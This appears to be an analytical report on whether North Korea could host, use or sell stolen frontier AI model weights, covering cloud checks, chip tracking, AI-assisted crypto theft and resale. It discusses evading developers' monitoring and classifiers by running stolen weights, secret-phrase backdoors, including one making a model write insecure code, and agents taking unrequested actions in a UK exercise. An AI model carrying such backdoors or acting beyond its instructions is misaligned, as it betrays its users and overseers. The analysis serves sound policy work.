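The sizes in this table are rough judgements based on cost, power and visibility, because nobody has observed North Korea doing any of these things with a frontier model.

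| Source of computers | Who must help or fail to notice | Plausible size | Who could shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud machines | A front or lender of an identity; the provider | A few servers easily, dozens with a convincing front | The provider or its government, within minutes |
| Owned servers in China or Russia | A seller, a landlord, the local police | A few to dozens; hundreds only with state consent | The host state, landlord or electricity supplier |
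| A friendly institution | A researcher and the administrators | A few; hundreds only with state consent | The institution or its ministry |
| Hijacked machines | The victim and its cloud provider | A few, for days or weeks | The victim or its provider |

North Korea would find it hard to keep hundreds of servers in one place without the host state's consent. It could spread a large operation over many small accounts, since each server can hold its own copy of the model. But each account would need its own name and payment method, and would be another place where someone could find the weights.

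### What the host could see

A computer must decrypt the weights to run the model. Encryption protects the file on a disk or in transit, but whoever controls the machine can normally read its memory. Newer data-centre chips can use encryption to hide a customer's data even from the cloud company, which makes casual copying much harder. But in 2025, researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat several such protections with cheap equipment. A determined intelligence service with that access should therefore be able to get the weights, and both China and Russia would have a strong reason to want them.

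North Korea could still use its own copy of the model if China or Russia also had one. It would lose little by sharing the weights if it wanted the model only to steal cryptocurrency, but much more if it hoped to sell them or to be the only state that had them.

The host could also watch what the model was doing. The text going in and out would show which companies the hackers were attacking or which weapons problem the engineers could not solve. For some uses, this would harm North Korea more than losing the model, because downloading another one would not make an exposed plan secret again. According to MSMT, a badly configured North Korean cloud storage server has already let 38 North's analysts study the operations of animators who were secretly working on foreign productions. If the owner of hijacked computers found the weights, its investigators might send them to the American developer,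 which would then learn of the leak.

China, at least, has tightened its surveillance of North Korean IT workers, according to *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026), which also describes the reported arrest of one in April 2025 for allegedly stealing Chinese military secrets. By July 2025 new workers were having trouble entering the country. Earlier, MSMT had reported that China gave no sign of acting on detailed information about four groups of these workers. Both accounts could be true if China acts mainly when it feels threatened itself. Whether Beijing or Moscow would have leverage over a stolen model is a separate question from how it would want to use that leverage.

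One North Korean company responded by leasing a building in Sinuiju, just inside the North Korean border, where its staff could use Chinese internet without entering China. A stolen model could run in the same kind of place. The host could not seize the machines or read their memory, although it could still cut the connection. But the model would still be running inside North Korea, and the operators would have to bring every server across the border. The better connection is also less of an advantage than it used to be, because Chinese and Russian telecommunications companies have been adding bandwidth inside North Korea, according to MSMT.

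North Korea could therefore run the stolen model on a small private installation or a large exposed one, but a mixed approach would probably suit it best. It could keep the stolen model on a few servers at home for planning and its most sensitive material, and use free models on rented machines for most of the work. The host would still see part of the work, but the only weights it would find are ones it could download itself. The stolen model would then add much less than it would if it ran on a cluster of 300 servers.

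### Customer checks and chip tracking

US law already bars American companies from serving North Korea, but cloud providers have difficulty knowing who their customers are. A January 2021 executive order directed the US Commerce Department to make providers verify the identities of foreign customers. The department published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when the administration changed a year later. The draft would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with dangerous potential. Running a stolen model involves no training, so only the identity check would have helped.

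China and Russia have stricter rules on paper. Chinese law requires internet companies to register their customers' real names, and Russia has required hosting companies to identify their customers since December 2023. These checks work against invented identities, but are much less effective when a real Chinese citizen opens the account for someone else, as Chinese citizens have done for North Koreans at banks. To catch that, a provider would have to ask where the money comes from and whether the customer has a plausible need for so many accelerators. Providers could ask this of a customer who wants 300 servers, but it would hardly be practical to ask everyone who wants a single server.

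US export controls leave a different gap, because they generally cover shipping a chip but not using it from another country. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a cloud company might need a licence if it knew that a customer from an arms-embargoed country was training a model for weapons or military intelligence. This warning, too, concerned training. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use directly, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval. In the same month the department opened the way for H200 sales to China, on conditions that included requiring buyers to check their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. This condition is the most relevant to North Korea, because most North Korean IT workers abroad live in China, but American officials have few ways to check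 what happens in a Chinese data centre.

Chip tracking is meant to counter smuggling. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that governments control advanced AI chips somewhat as they control the materials for nuclear weapons. They would license sales, keep track of who holds the chips, and require built-in features that confirm a chip's location or disable it when someone moves it without permission. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips, but it was still a bill at the start of 2026. By then Nvidia had built software that can report where its chips are, but customers decide whether to install it, and smugglers would not. Chinese data centres are also unlikely to install it voluntarily, because Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected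 tracking and shut-off features in its chips.

Location checks are particularly weak at the North Korean border. In the usual design, a trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an uncertainty of one millisecond in the round trip makes the distance uncertain by 100 kilometres. Such a check could show that a chip sold to Singapore had moved to north-eastern China, but not whether it was in Dandong or across the river in Sinuiju, North Korea. It also wouldn't detect a North Korean renting a chip in a Shenyang data centre, because it checks only where the chip is, not who is using it.

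### Whether cloud rental makes chip sanctions irrelevant

In its early survey, 38 North warned that cloud computing could negate sanctions and export controls, which mainly target physical goods. This is largely right for small uses. Four rented servers would cost about $70,000 a month at the price assumed above, which is what seven IT workers must earn under the quota that MSMT describes. No customer check now in force would reliably detect an account of that size.

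The argument is weaker for large-scale uses. A country that owns its accelerators can run them for years without anyone's permission, while one that rents them depends on the provider every day, leaves a trail of payments, and can lose access within hours. Chip sanctions push North Korea toward renting, which keeps its work where others can find it. Foreign governments have sometimes acted on what they found. The Netherlands has shut down some of the criminal services on Dutch servers that North Korean hackers used, and Greig reports that surveillance in Laos drove IT workers out of the capital.

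Sanctions on chips and checks on cloud customers therefore depend on each other. North Korea could rent much of the hardware it cannot import if cloud providers did not check their customers, and those checks would achieve little if it could import accelerators freely. Both measures are weakest when a host state knowingly allows a large installation, because neither an American customer-identification rule nor a tracking chip can make that state switch the machines off.

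## Hacking and theft

North Korea would probably use a stolen model for hacking first. It already has hackers and targets, a few servers would be enough to start, and its operators have used language models since at least early 2024. The stolen model would be worth using only if it helped them steal more money or secrets than the AI tools they already know.

### AI tools that North Korean hackers already use

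In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, the espionage group, had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, which run language models on the user's own computer. Kimsuky had also added a document search tool, which finds relevant passages in a collection of files and gives them to the model. An operator can use it to question thousands of stolen documents without sending any of them to an outside company. Computers that Genians linked to the group also had software for building agents, the coding tool Cursor, and speech-to-text software that could make recorded calls searchable. AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) notes that the findings could not be independently verified. Installed software is also better evidence of a group's plans than of its achievements, although Genians did find decoy documents about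 finance and cryptocurrency that looked AI-generated.

The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* calls Ollama, GPT4All and Msty open models, but they are programs for loading models. Kimsuky's use of them therefore doesn't show which model it runs or how large that model is. All three programs work on an ordinary PC with a small model, so using them is much less demanding than serving a frontier model with a trillion parameters. The article is right that no provider can watch what the group does with them. But Kimsuky also uses Cursor, which normally sends its users' code to hosted models, so the group does not seem to have given up commercial services.

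Developers have several times caught North Koreans using hosted models. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI said they had closed the accounts of a group that overlaps with Kimsuky. The group had used OpenAI's models to identify experts on North Korea, research publicly known software flaws, write simple scripts and draft deceptive emails. OpenAI thought at the time that its models gave such groups little beyond what ordinary tools offered. In November 2025 Google reported that a group overlapping with TraderTraitor, the cryptocurrency thieves, had used its Gemini models to write code, improve its tools and research ways to exploit software.

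AI's largest effect has been on North Korea's IT-worker scheme. Anthropic's August 2025 misuse report describes North Korean workers who seemed unable to write basic code or hold a professional conversation in English, but who used Claude to get jobs at large American technology companies and do the work. Anthropic concluded that the regime no longer had to train each worker for years. The security company CrowdStrike, cited by Fortune (2026), found that the scheme's activity doubled in 2025. That fits Anthropic's account, though CrowdStrike's count does not show how much of the growth came from AI.

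North Korea does not need stolen weights for these cases, because they involve ordinary tasks such as coding and translation, which hosted models do unless the user's harmful purpose is obvious.

### The Binance theft

On the evening of 29 October 2026, hackers emptied the internet-connected wallets of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They stole about $6.3 billion on ten blockchains, the public ledgers that record who owns which coins, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Most of it left in about 20 minutes, according to the analysis firm TRM Labs, quoted in CBS News' *$6.3 billion Binance hack was likely work of North Korea*. Binance stopped withdrawals for a few days and replaced the coins from its own reserves.

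Binance first blamed an engineer's laptop but soon found other points of entry. It later said the hackers had reached engineers' computers through a fake job interview and a tampered software tool, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The breach began in June and spread through September and October until it exposed the systems of Binance's wallet developers. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, adds that the hackers also used one of Binance's internal AI tools. Kanchwala, in *How Did Binance Get Hacked?*, describes that tool as part of their route to the systems that sign transfers. This account may still change because the hackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went.

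TRM Labs, Elliptic and Chainalysis, three firms that trace cryptocurrency, blamed North Korea for the theft within about a day. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) explains that the firms recognise the way North Korean hackers prepare wallets, make test payments and launder the proceeds. Elliptic also linked one of the wallets that received the money to an earlier theft from the exchange Bitget. On 31 October the FBI said that North Korea "was responsible" and named TraderTraitor (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

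Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, denied on 3 November that North Korea was involved in the Binance hack. She called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation" and accused the United States of blindly blaming North Korea for major cyber incidents (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*). North Korea has denied most of the attacks attributed to it. The evidence against it is fairly strong here, because blockchains are public and other analysts can check the link to the Bitget theft.

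North Korea could not keep everything it took. Much of the money was in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth one dollar each and can block any wallet that holds them. Thirty-seven minutes after the main transfers, Tether froze about $971 million, and Circle froze another $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which relies on TRM's figures. White puts the total frozen soon after the theft at about $3 billion, of which $2.4 billion was in these two companies' coins. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026) counted more than $2.9 billion frozen, seized or returned by 23 November, or about 46 percent of the amount stolen. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so no company can freeze them in the same way.

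The theft was about four times the size of the one from Bybit in February 2025. It was also far more than North Korea stole in earlier years. Chainalysis counted $660.5 million in 2023 and $1.34 billion in 2024, according to The Record, and about $2 billion in 2025. The Bybit theft made up three-quarters of the 2025 total. North Korea's income from theft therefore depends heavily on one or two very large thefts, which matters for judging the value of more hacking capacity.

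Whether the Binance hackers used AI is unknown. The headline of Constantin (2026), *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, states AI use as fact, but the article reports it as an unconfirmed suspicion. The experts it cites believe the hackers may use models to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees, and they point to the growing complexity and precision of recent attacks. This is weak evidence, because an experienced team with five months to prepare could be precise without AI.

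The only AI tool known to have played a part belonged to Binance. Companies increasingly connect such tools to their code and internal systems, so a hacker who gets inside may find a capable model that already has access to important systems. North Korea could benefit from that without stealing a frontier model.

### How good frontier models are at hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

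Once someone has found a flaw in a program, turning it into access used to take a specialist days or weeks. A model that is much better at this step would therefore help most with flaws that have already been found, including those that a software company has fixed but whose patches its customers have not yet installed. North Korea would have to act quickly, because if the trend held, typical frontier models reached the level of Mythos Preview around November 2026, and open-weight models will follow.

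Attackers already get substantial help from weaker models. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

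Those attackers relied on the same alternatives that North Korea has now. If a cheap model is good enough against careless companies, stolen weights would help mostly in attacks on careful targets, which should include large cryptocurrency exchanges and defence ministries.

### Where a stolen model would help

North Korean groups choose their targets from public profiles, company websites and material they have already stolen. Small models can summarise all of this, and Kimsuky apparently has the software to do it privately. A frontier model would be better at finding links between documents in a very large, disorderly collection, such as an engineer's complaint in one email and a system diagram in another. This would save analysts time, but the gain would be modest.

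Deceiving staff depends less on writing ability than one might expect. In November 2026 the FBI disrupted FaceStealer, a scheme in which North Korean hackers stole more than $400 million in 18 months through fake video meetings. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reports that the hackers sent invitations from earlier victims' accounts and used those victims' chat histories to tailor their messages. The other participants shown in the meetings were mostly recordings of real victims, though the hackers sometimes used AI to fake videos of well-known figures in the industry. An FBI agent said it was unclear whether the scheme played any part in the Binance theft.

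FaceStealer worked because the targets knew and trusted the people who seemed to be inviting them, and a stolen model can't supply that trust. A free model can already write a convincing message in good English. A better one might help in some cases by staying convincing for longer in a live conversation with a suspicious engineer.

Stolen weights would probably add the most in finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers watch hosted models most closely for this kind of request, and Anthropic's most capable public models have classifiers that screen for it. Someone running stolen weights would face neither obstacle. But the developer can let software companies use the model to find and fix flaws before anyone steals it, and a fixed flaw cannot be used against a customer who has installed the update. The thief's best chances would be in software that nobody had checked with a comparable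 model, which could well include an exchange's own internal programs.

Once inside a network, hackers have to learn how an unfamiliar company works without attracting attention. The Binance hackers took almost five months from the first breach to the theft. An AI agent can read internal documentation and code far faster than a person, and several agents could work in different networks at once. A hosted model could do the same work, but its developer might notice a long operation and stop it.

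Speed also brings risk, because an agent might take an action nobody asked for, as some did in the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise. That could expose months of preparation or take the agent into a Chinese or Russian company's network. A careful team would probably let the agent read and plan but keep a person in charge of every step that might alert the target's defenders.

Laundering is already automated and does not seem to need AI. After the Binance theft, the launderers made about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets and switched to a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to Elliptic figures cited in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Elliptic's co-founder thought this was probably ordinary automation overseen by people, not an AI agent. Chainalysis similarly saw prepared procedures that started the next step as soon as money arrived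 in a wallet. A frontier model could write such programs faster, but the launderers already have them.

### The NSA's encryption warning

A model that could break encryption might make most of these stages unnecessary. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American cybersecurity bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the companies had warned the government privately. The NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government and military networks to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

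Some coverage exaggerated the discoveries. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) acknowledges in its text that no AI company has publicly announced breaking RSA, a standard method for protecting data online. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. The three agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

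Anthropic published one relevant discovery a few days before the warning, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which is a family of methods that includes some of the new quantum-resistant standards. The company said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, say it is unclear whether the agencies had this result in mind, since the NSA referred to several companies and did not change its lattice-based standards.

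Stolen weights alone would probably not give North Korea the undisclosed discoveries. Weights reflect a model's training data, so a result that the model worked out after training would be in the developer's files, not in the weights. To get the result from the model, North Korea would have to ask the right question, pay for what might be a very large number of attempts, and employ cryptographers who could tell a correct attack from a plausible mistake. A hacker inside the developer's network would do better to steal the paper describing the result, which is a much smaller file. A newer model trained on the developer's unpublished results would be an exception, because it might be able to reproduce them.

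Knowing that a discovery exists makes it easier to repeat. The NSA's guidance lists several encryption methods that operators should remove, including some that cryptocurrencies use. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken them, and it had never approved them for its most sensitive systems. But a thief with a strong enough model would know where to start looking. If North Korea could forge the digital signatures that authorise cryptocurrency payments, it could empty wallets without deceiving anyone or breaking into an exchange. It would have to do this sparingly, because an obvious series of thefts would reveal the method and could destroy the value of the coins. Nothing public suggests that any model can forge these signatures today.

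### More attacks or more money

Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* (April 2026) argues that AI agents would help North Korea a great deal, because almost every stage of a theft takes skilled labour, which the country has in limited supply, and a capable model could make a junior operator as useful as a senior one. A productivity gain of 20 to 30 percent would be enough to matter. Recorded Future sells intelligence about such threats, so it has an interest in taking them seriously, but the arithmetic partly supports its claim. If a 25 percent gain in productivity increased the amount stolen by the same share, it would have been worth $500 million in 2025, or about $170 million over the four months in which a stolen model might stay ahead. Renting four servers for that time would cost about $280,000. Even if a free model supplied nine-tenths of the gain, the remaining $17 million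 would cover the rent 60 times over.

There is some evidence that labour is scarce. The FBI says that FaceStealer gave the hackers a rapidly growing pool of stolen accounts and contacts, and that they sometimes waited months before using one. They may have waited to avoid suspicion, but they may also have had more leads than people to follow them up. If so, AI agents could work through the backlog.

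The weak point in the argument is the assumption that income rises with effort. A rough model of the money is:

*money kept = attacks attempted × share that succeed × average amount stolen × share that North Korea can spend*

Agents would raise the number of attacks, and a better model might raise the share that succeed. Neither would change the other two terms much. The sanctions monitors at MSMT, whose figures Recorded Future cites, counted $2.8 billion stolen in more than 40 thefts between January 2024 and September 2025, or about two thefts a month. Excluding the Bybit theft, the average was roughly $30 million. If agents doubled the pace for four months, North Korea would carry out eight more thefts of that size, worth about $240 million before freezes and fees. Matching the roughly $3.4 billion that nobody froze after the Binance theft would take about 110 thefts of that size.

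A few more thefts as large as the one from Binance would change this calculation, but few exchanges hold that much in wallets connected to the internet, and those that do have presumably improved their defences since October. A stolen model might still help North Korea get into one of them. Whether it would is the largest uncertainty in any estimate of how much North Korea would earn from the weights.

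The share of the stolen money that North Korea can spend looks like the tightest limit. More than three weeks after the Binance theft, $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, on top of the frozen money, according to Elliptic's figures in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Only about $1.1 billion had moved further. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands its coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If so, North Korea may already have its money, and the launderers now carry the risk. They would presumably pay less for the next batch if they could not sell this one. North Korea can avoid some of this by paying suppliers directly in stablecoins, as White notes, but issuers can freeze those coins.

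Unmonitored agents would therefore probably bring North Korea more thefts of ordinary size and a smaller increase in the money it can spend. That would be a very good return on a few servers, but a poor one on a year and $10 million spent stealing the weights if a free model could deliver most of the same gain. North Korea could improve the return by also selling the weights.

Espionage does not have the same limit, because North Korea does not need to launder stolen documents or find a buyer for them. A stolen file is useful as soon as someone in Pyongyang understands it, and Kimsuky could use AI agents to break into more ministries, universities and arms manufacturers. Free models can read most of the files it would find there. A frontier model would help more with highly technical files, such as a weapons company's design data, which a weaker model might misread.

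## Selling or trading the weights

North Korea could sell a copy of the weights and keep using its own, so the income would add to whatever its hackers earned. No sale of a frontier model's weights is publicly known, so any price is a guess. Banerjee suggests in the post *Why Steal Model Weights?* that some countries might pay $100 million or more, but gives no calculation for the figure and wrote the post in little more than an hour.

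Banerjee's figure is small next to North Korea's larger thefts. According to Reddy (2026), in *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*, hackers took $351.6 million from the exchange in September 2026, and its head thought North Koreans were probably responsible. That is three and a half times Banerjee's figure, and the Binance theft a month later was 63 times that figure. But stolen coins are worth less than their face value. Companies and governments froze or recovered about 46 percent of the Binance money, and launderers take a share of the rest. If the same percentage were lost from another theft, $100 million in cash or goods from a foreign government would be worth at least as much to North Korea as $185 million in stolen coins.

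### What the weights are worth to a buyer

Banerjee gives three reasons to doubt that weights would sell for much. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, a buyer could not profit by serving the model to the public, and the weights reveal little about how the developer trained them.

The first reason is mostly right. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For hacking, the gap is six to seven months, according to its *Open-weight models*. Estimates for China differ more. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at about 3 percent. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months. These estimates conflict less than they seem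 to, because a gap of a few percent on a test can take months to close. Epoch's four-month gap, for example, is 8 points on a scale where GPT-5 scores around 150, or about 5 percent.

A short lead makes delay expensive. Suppose that the model's value to a buyer in any month is proportional to the months of lead it still has. The total value is then:

*value to the buyer = constant × (months of lead at the theft − months before the buyer can use it)²*

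With a six-month lead in hacking, a buyer who has the model running two months after the theft gets four times as much from it as one who takes four months. If the lead is only four months, the slower buyer gets nothing. Strangers who don't trust each other usually negotiate slowly, and here the delay would use up most of the model's value to the buyer.

Banerjee's second reason is also sound. By the earlier estimates, a rented server costs $576 a day and might produce 80 million tokens, which would bring in $400 at $5 per million. The operator would have to charge more than $7 per million just to cover the rent, while the original developer has cheaper computing and could respond by releasing a better model. Customers with something to hide might pay extra, but they can also use an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

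The third reason depends on the buyer. Weights show the model's architecture. According to one answer in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, the file lists the model's blocks of numbers and their sizes, usually with informative names. The architecture would mean little to a criminal but could interest a company that designs its own models.

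Such a company would pay most for a model that its developer had not released. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be quite valuable if it sped up AI research. If a Chinese developer spent $2 billion a year on research, and a stolen model made this work 10 percent more productive for six months, the gain would be $100 million, the same as Banerjee's guess. An effect of that size is plausible for something like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, but $100 million looks far too high for a model that anyone can already use through a website.

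### Distillation as a cheaper source

Chinese companies may already be getting much of what they want from American models without buying weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

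The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also bought resold access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that forward requests to American models and hide where the requests came from. The agencies concluded that distillation had made the companies' development much faster and cheaper.

Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its sources, and both came out later in 2025. China rejects the general charge. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

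If the agencies are broadly right, distillation greatly lowers Chinese demand for the weights of released models. Ten billion tokens at an assumed $25 per million would cost $250,000, which is 1/400 of Banerjee's price, and the buyer would avoid dealing with North Korea.

This source may not last. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in an April memo that models built on distillation would lose ground as American companies got better at detecting it (quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The three agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, which makes the copied data less useful. Someone who holds the weights avoids both problems and can generate as many examples as their computers allow. They can also read the probability the model gave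 to every possible next token, which teaches a student model more than the finished text does.

Chinese companies also can't distill a model they can't access, so they would still have a reason to buy the weights of an unreleased one. They would have more reason to buy a released model's weights if American developers succeed in blocking distillation.

### The possible buyers

The entries in this table are judgements, since no such sale is known.

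| Buyer | What the weights would add | Chips to run them | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI companies | A teacher for their own models and a look at a rival's design | Enough | High: foreign customers, American chips, prosecution |
| Chinese intelligence agencies | Hacking help without refusals or monitoring | Enough | Moderate: a dispute with Washington |
| Russia | A larger step up, because its own models are weaker | Few, but enough for state use | Low: already under heavy sanctions |
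| Iran | Help with hacking and intelligence | Very few | Low in trade, but possibly military |
| Other states | Little for most; more for those with AI programmes | Mostly few; the exceptions rely on American chips | High for American partners |
| Criminals | A few months' lead over free models | Rented or hijacked | Arrest, which they risk anyway |

Chinese companies have the hardware to run very large models. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows the industry, lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion, so their makers could presumably run a stolen American model. But buying one would carry serious legal risks. American prosecutors already pursue similar cases, and in 2024 they indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios notes. Buying from North Korea would also violate sanctions.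 A company could, however, keep the weights private and publish only a model trained on their output, which outsiders would find hard to tell apart from ordinary distillation.

Chinese intelligence agencies might want the model, but they are capable of stealing it themselves. If North Korea ran it in a Chinese data centre, the agencies might also copy it there without paying.

Russia would gain more, because it is further behind. It depends wholly on smuggling and Chinese exports for its AI chips, according to the background text of a forecasting question, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*. This is a weak source, but Western export controls make the claim believable. The chip shortage would stop Russia from offering a stolen model to millions of users, but a few dozen servers would be enough for an intelligence service. Russia can also download Chinese models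 for free, which limits what it should pay for stolen weights.

The states that seem the best customers for the weights are the least likely to buy them. The United Arab Emirates, for example, once bought North Korean missiles and now has large AI data centres, but these run on American chips, and the US government could cut off the supply. States with little to fear from the US government mostly have no use for a trillion-parameter model.

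Criminals could pay millions at most, and they already have good free tools. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A criminal buyer would also be more likely than a government to resell or leak the weights.

### Selling a secret that anyone can copy

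A buyer would want to check what was in the file before paying, but would no longer need to pay once they had the whole file. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962. North Korea could avoid this problem by running the model on its own server and letting the buyer send questions. But this would not prove that it had the weights, because a seller without them could forward the questions to the real Claude or GPT through a false account, as the transfer stations do.

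A careful buyer would therefore ask for something that only the holder of the weights could do. For example, the buyer could send a few hundred invented facts and ask the seller to train the model on them overnight. A seller could do the same with a good open-weight model, so the buyer would also have to set problems that no free model can solve. An unreleased model would be easier to verify in one way, because the seller could not be forwarding questions to a public version, but the buyer would also have no public version to compare it with.

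The weights would be simple to deliver. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second, and it also fits on a pocket-sized drive. Navies and customs officers have seized many North Korean arms shipments, but they would have no such cargo to look for here.

North Korea could probably charge a high price only for the first sale, because each buyer could then resell the weights at almost no cost and compete with it. A buyer who paid extra for exclusivity could not enforce it, and would expect North Korea to sell again. North Korea could make tiny changes to each copy to identify which buyer had resold it, but would have little legal recourse against that buyer.

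A developer might also recognise its own model. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, which the developer could then enter into any suspicious online service. This works only if the developer can query the model, so it would deter a buyer who planned to serve it publicly much more than an intelligence agency that kept it on a closed network. It also wouldn't identify the thief. The buyer, in turn, has to worry that North Korea trained in a secret phrase of its own, perhaps one that makes the model write insecure code.

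North Korea might also find buyers hard to trust, since an American agent could pose as one. It may have dealt with an impostor before. In the 2020 documentary *The Mole*, a man posing as a private arms dealer travels to Pyongyang in 2017 and receives an offer of short- and intermediate-range missiles. In a study reposted by The Republic of Agora (2023), the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says it is unclear whether the film is truthful.

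### The Shadow Brokers' auction

The best-known attempt to sell stolen digital secrets in public failed. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered hacking tools it had taken from the NSA. It gave some away as proof, and experts thought these looked genuine. The group asked for about half a billion dollars in bitcoin but had received only $24 after the first few days (Hackett, 2016, *Hackers Have Allegedly Stolen NSA-Linked ‘Cyber Weapons’ and Are Auctioning Them Off*). By the end of October, it had received about $1,400 from 69 bids (Fortune, 2016).

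The auction's rules may have discouraged bidders, according to SC Magazine, because only one could win and the losers would not get their money back. Researchers also called the auction a joke because bitcoin payments are so easy to trace (IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers cancel auction of alleged stolen NSA cyberweapons*). The group then promised to publish everything if the public contributed 10,000 bitcoins, and later offered tools one by one. By January 2017 it had received about 10 bitcoins, or $7,800, and it announced that it was giving up (Vice's *NSA Exploit Peddlers The Shadow Brokers Call It Quits*). As it left, it released nearly 60 more Windows tools, apparently in a last effort to convince buyers (Dark Reading's *Shadow Brokers Calls It Quits After Failing To Get Buyers*, 2017). In April it published the rest of the auctioned tools for free (Clary's *The Shadow Brokers Dump NSA Trove,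 Go Out with a Whimper*, 2017).

The Shadow Brokers may never have been serious about selling. Most observers at the time thought the group wanted attention, and many suspected Russia was behind it. Its tiny receipts are therefore weaker evidence about the market for stolen secrets than they seem, and private buyers do pay well for hacking tools. But a public sale of weights would face the same problems with proof and payment. It would also alert the developer, just as the NSA was able to warn Microsoft about a stolen Windows flaw before the group released it.

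Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, argued that the Shadow Brokers' tools were worth much more if kept secret, and that anyone hoarding them was in danger from half the world's intelligence agencies. Both points apply to weights and favour a quiet sale to one government. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which the United States later blamed on North Korea, spread through one of the Windows flaws that the Shadow Brokers had published a month earlier. If the attribution is right, North Korea got one of the best tools in the collection for free by waiting until it was published.

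### What happened to the missile trade

North Korea is willing to sell dangerous technology. Kim Jong Il told South Korean media executives in August 2000 that his country exported missiles to Iran and Syria for hard currency (Wagner, *U.S.-North Korea Missile, Terrorism Talks Resume*). The US State Department estimated that North Korea had earned nearly $1 billion from missile sales over the previous decade (Wisconsin Project, *North Korea Missile Update*, 2000). That averages about $100 million a year, the same as Banerjee's guess for one set of weights.

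The decline of North Korea's missile trade is directly relevant to selling weights. In *Ballistic Trajectory*, Pollack used American government data to reconstruct deliveries and found that North Korea supplied more than 40 percent of the roughly 1,200 ballistic missile systems that developing countries received between 1987 and 2009. Over 80 percent of North Korea's deliveries came before 1994. The organised effort to intercept such shipments began only in 2003, so it can't explain the drop. Pollack mainly blames falling demand: some customers had all the missiles they wanted, some gave in to American pressure, and others had learned to make their own.

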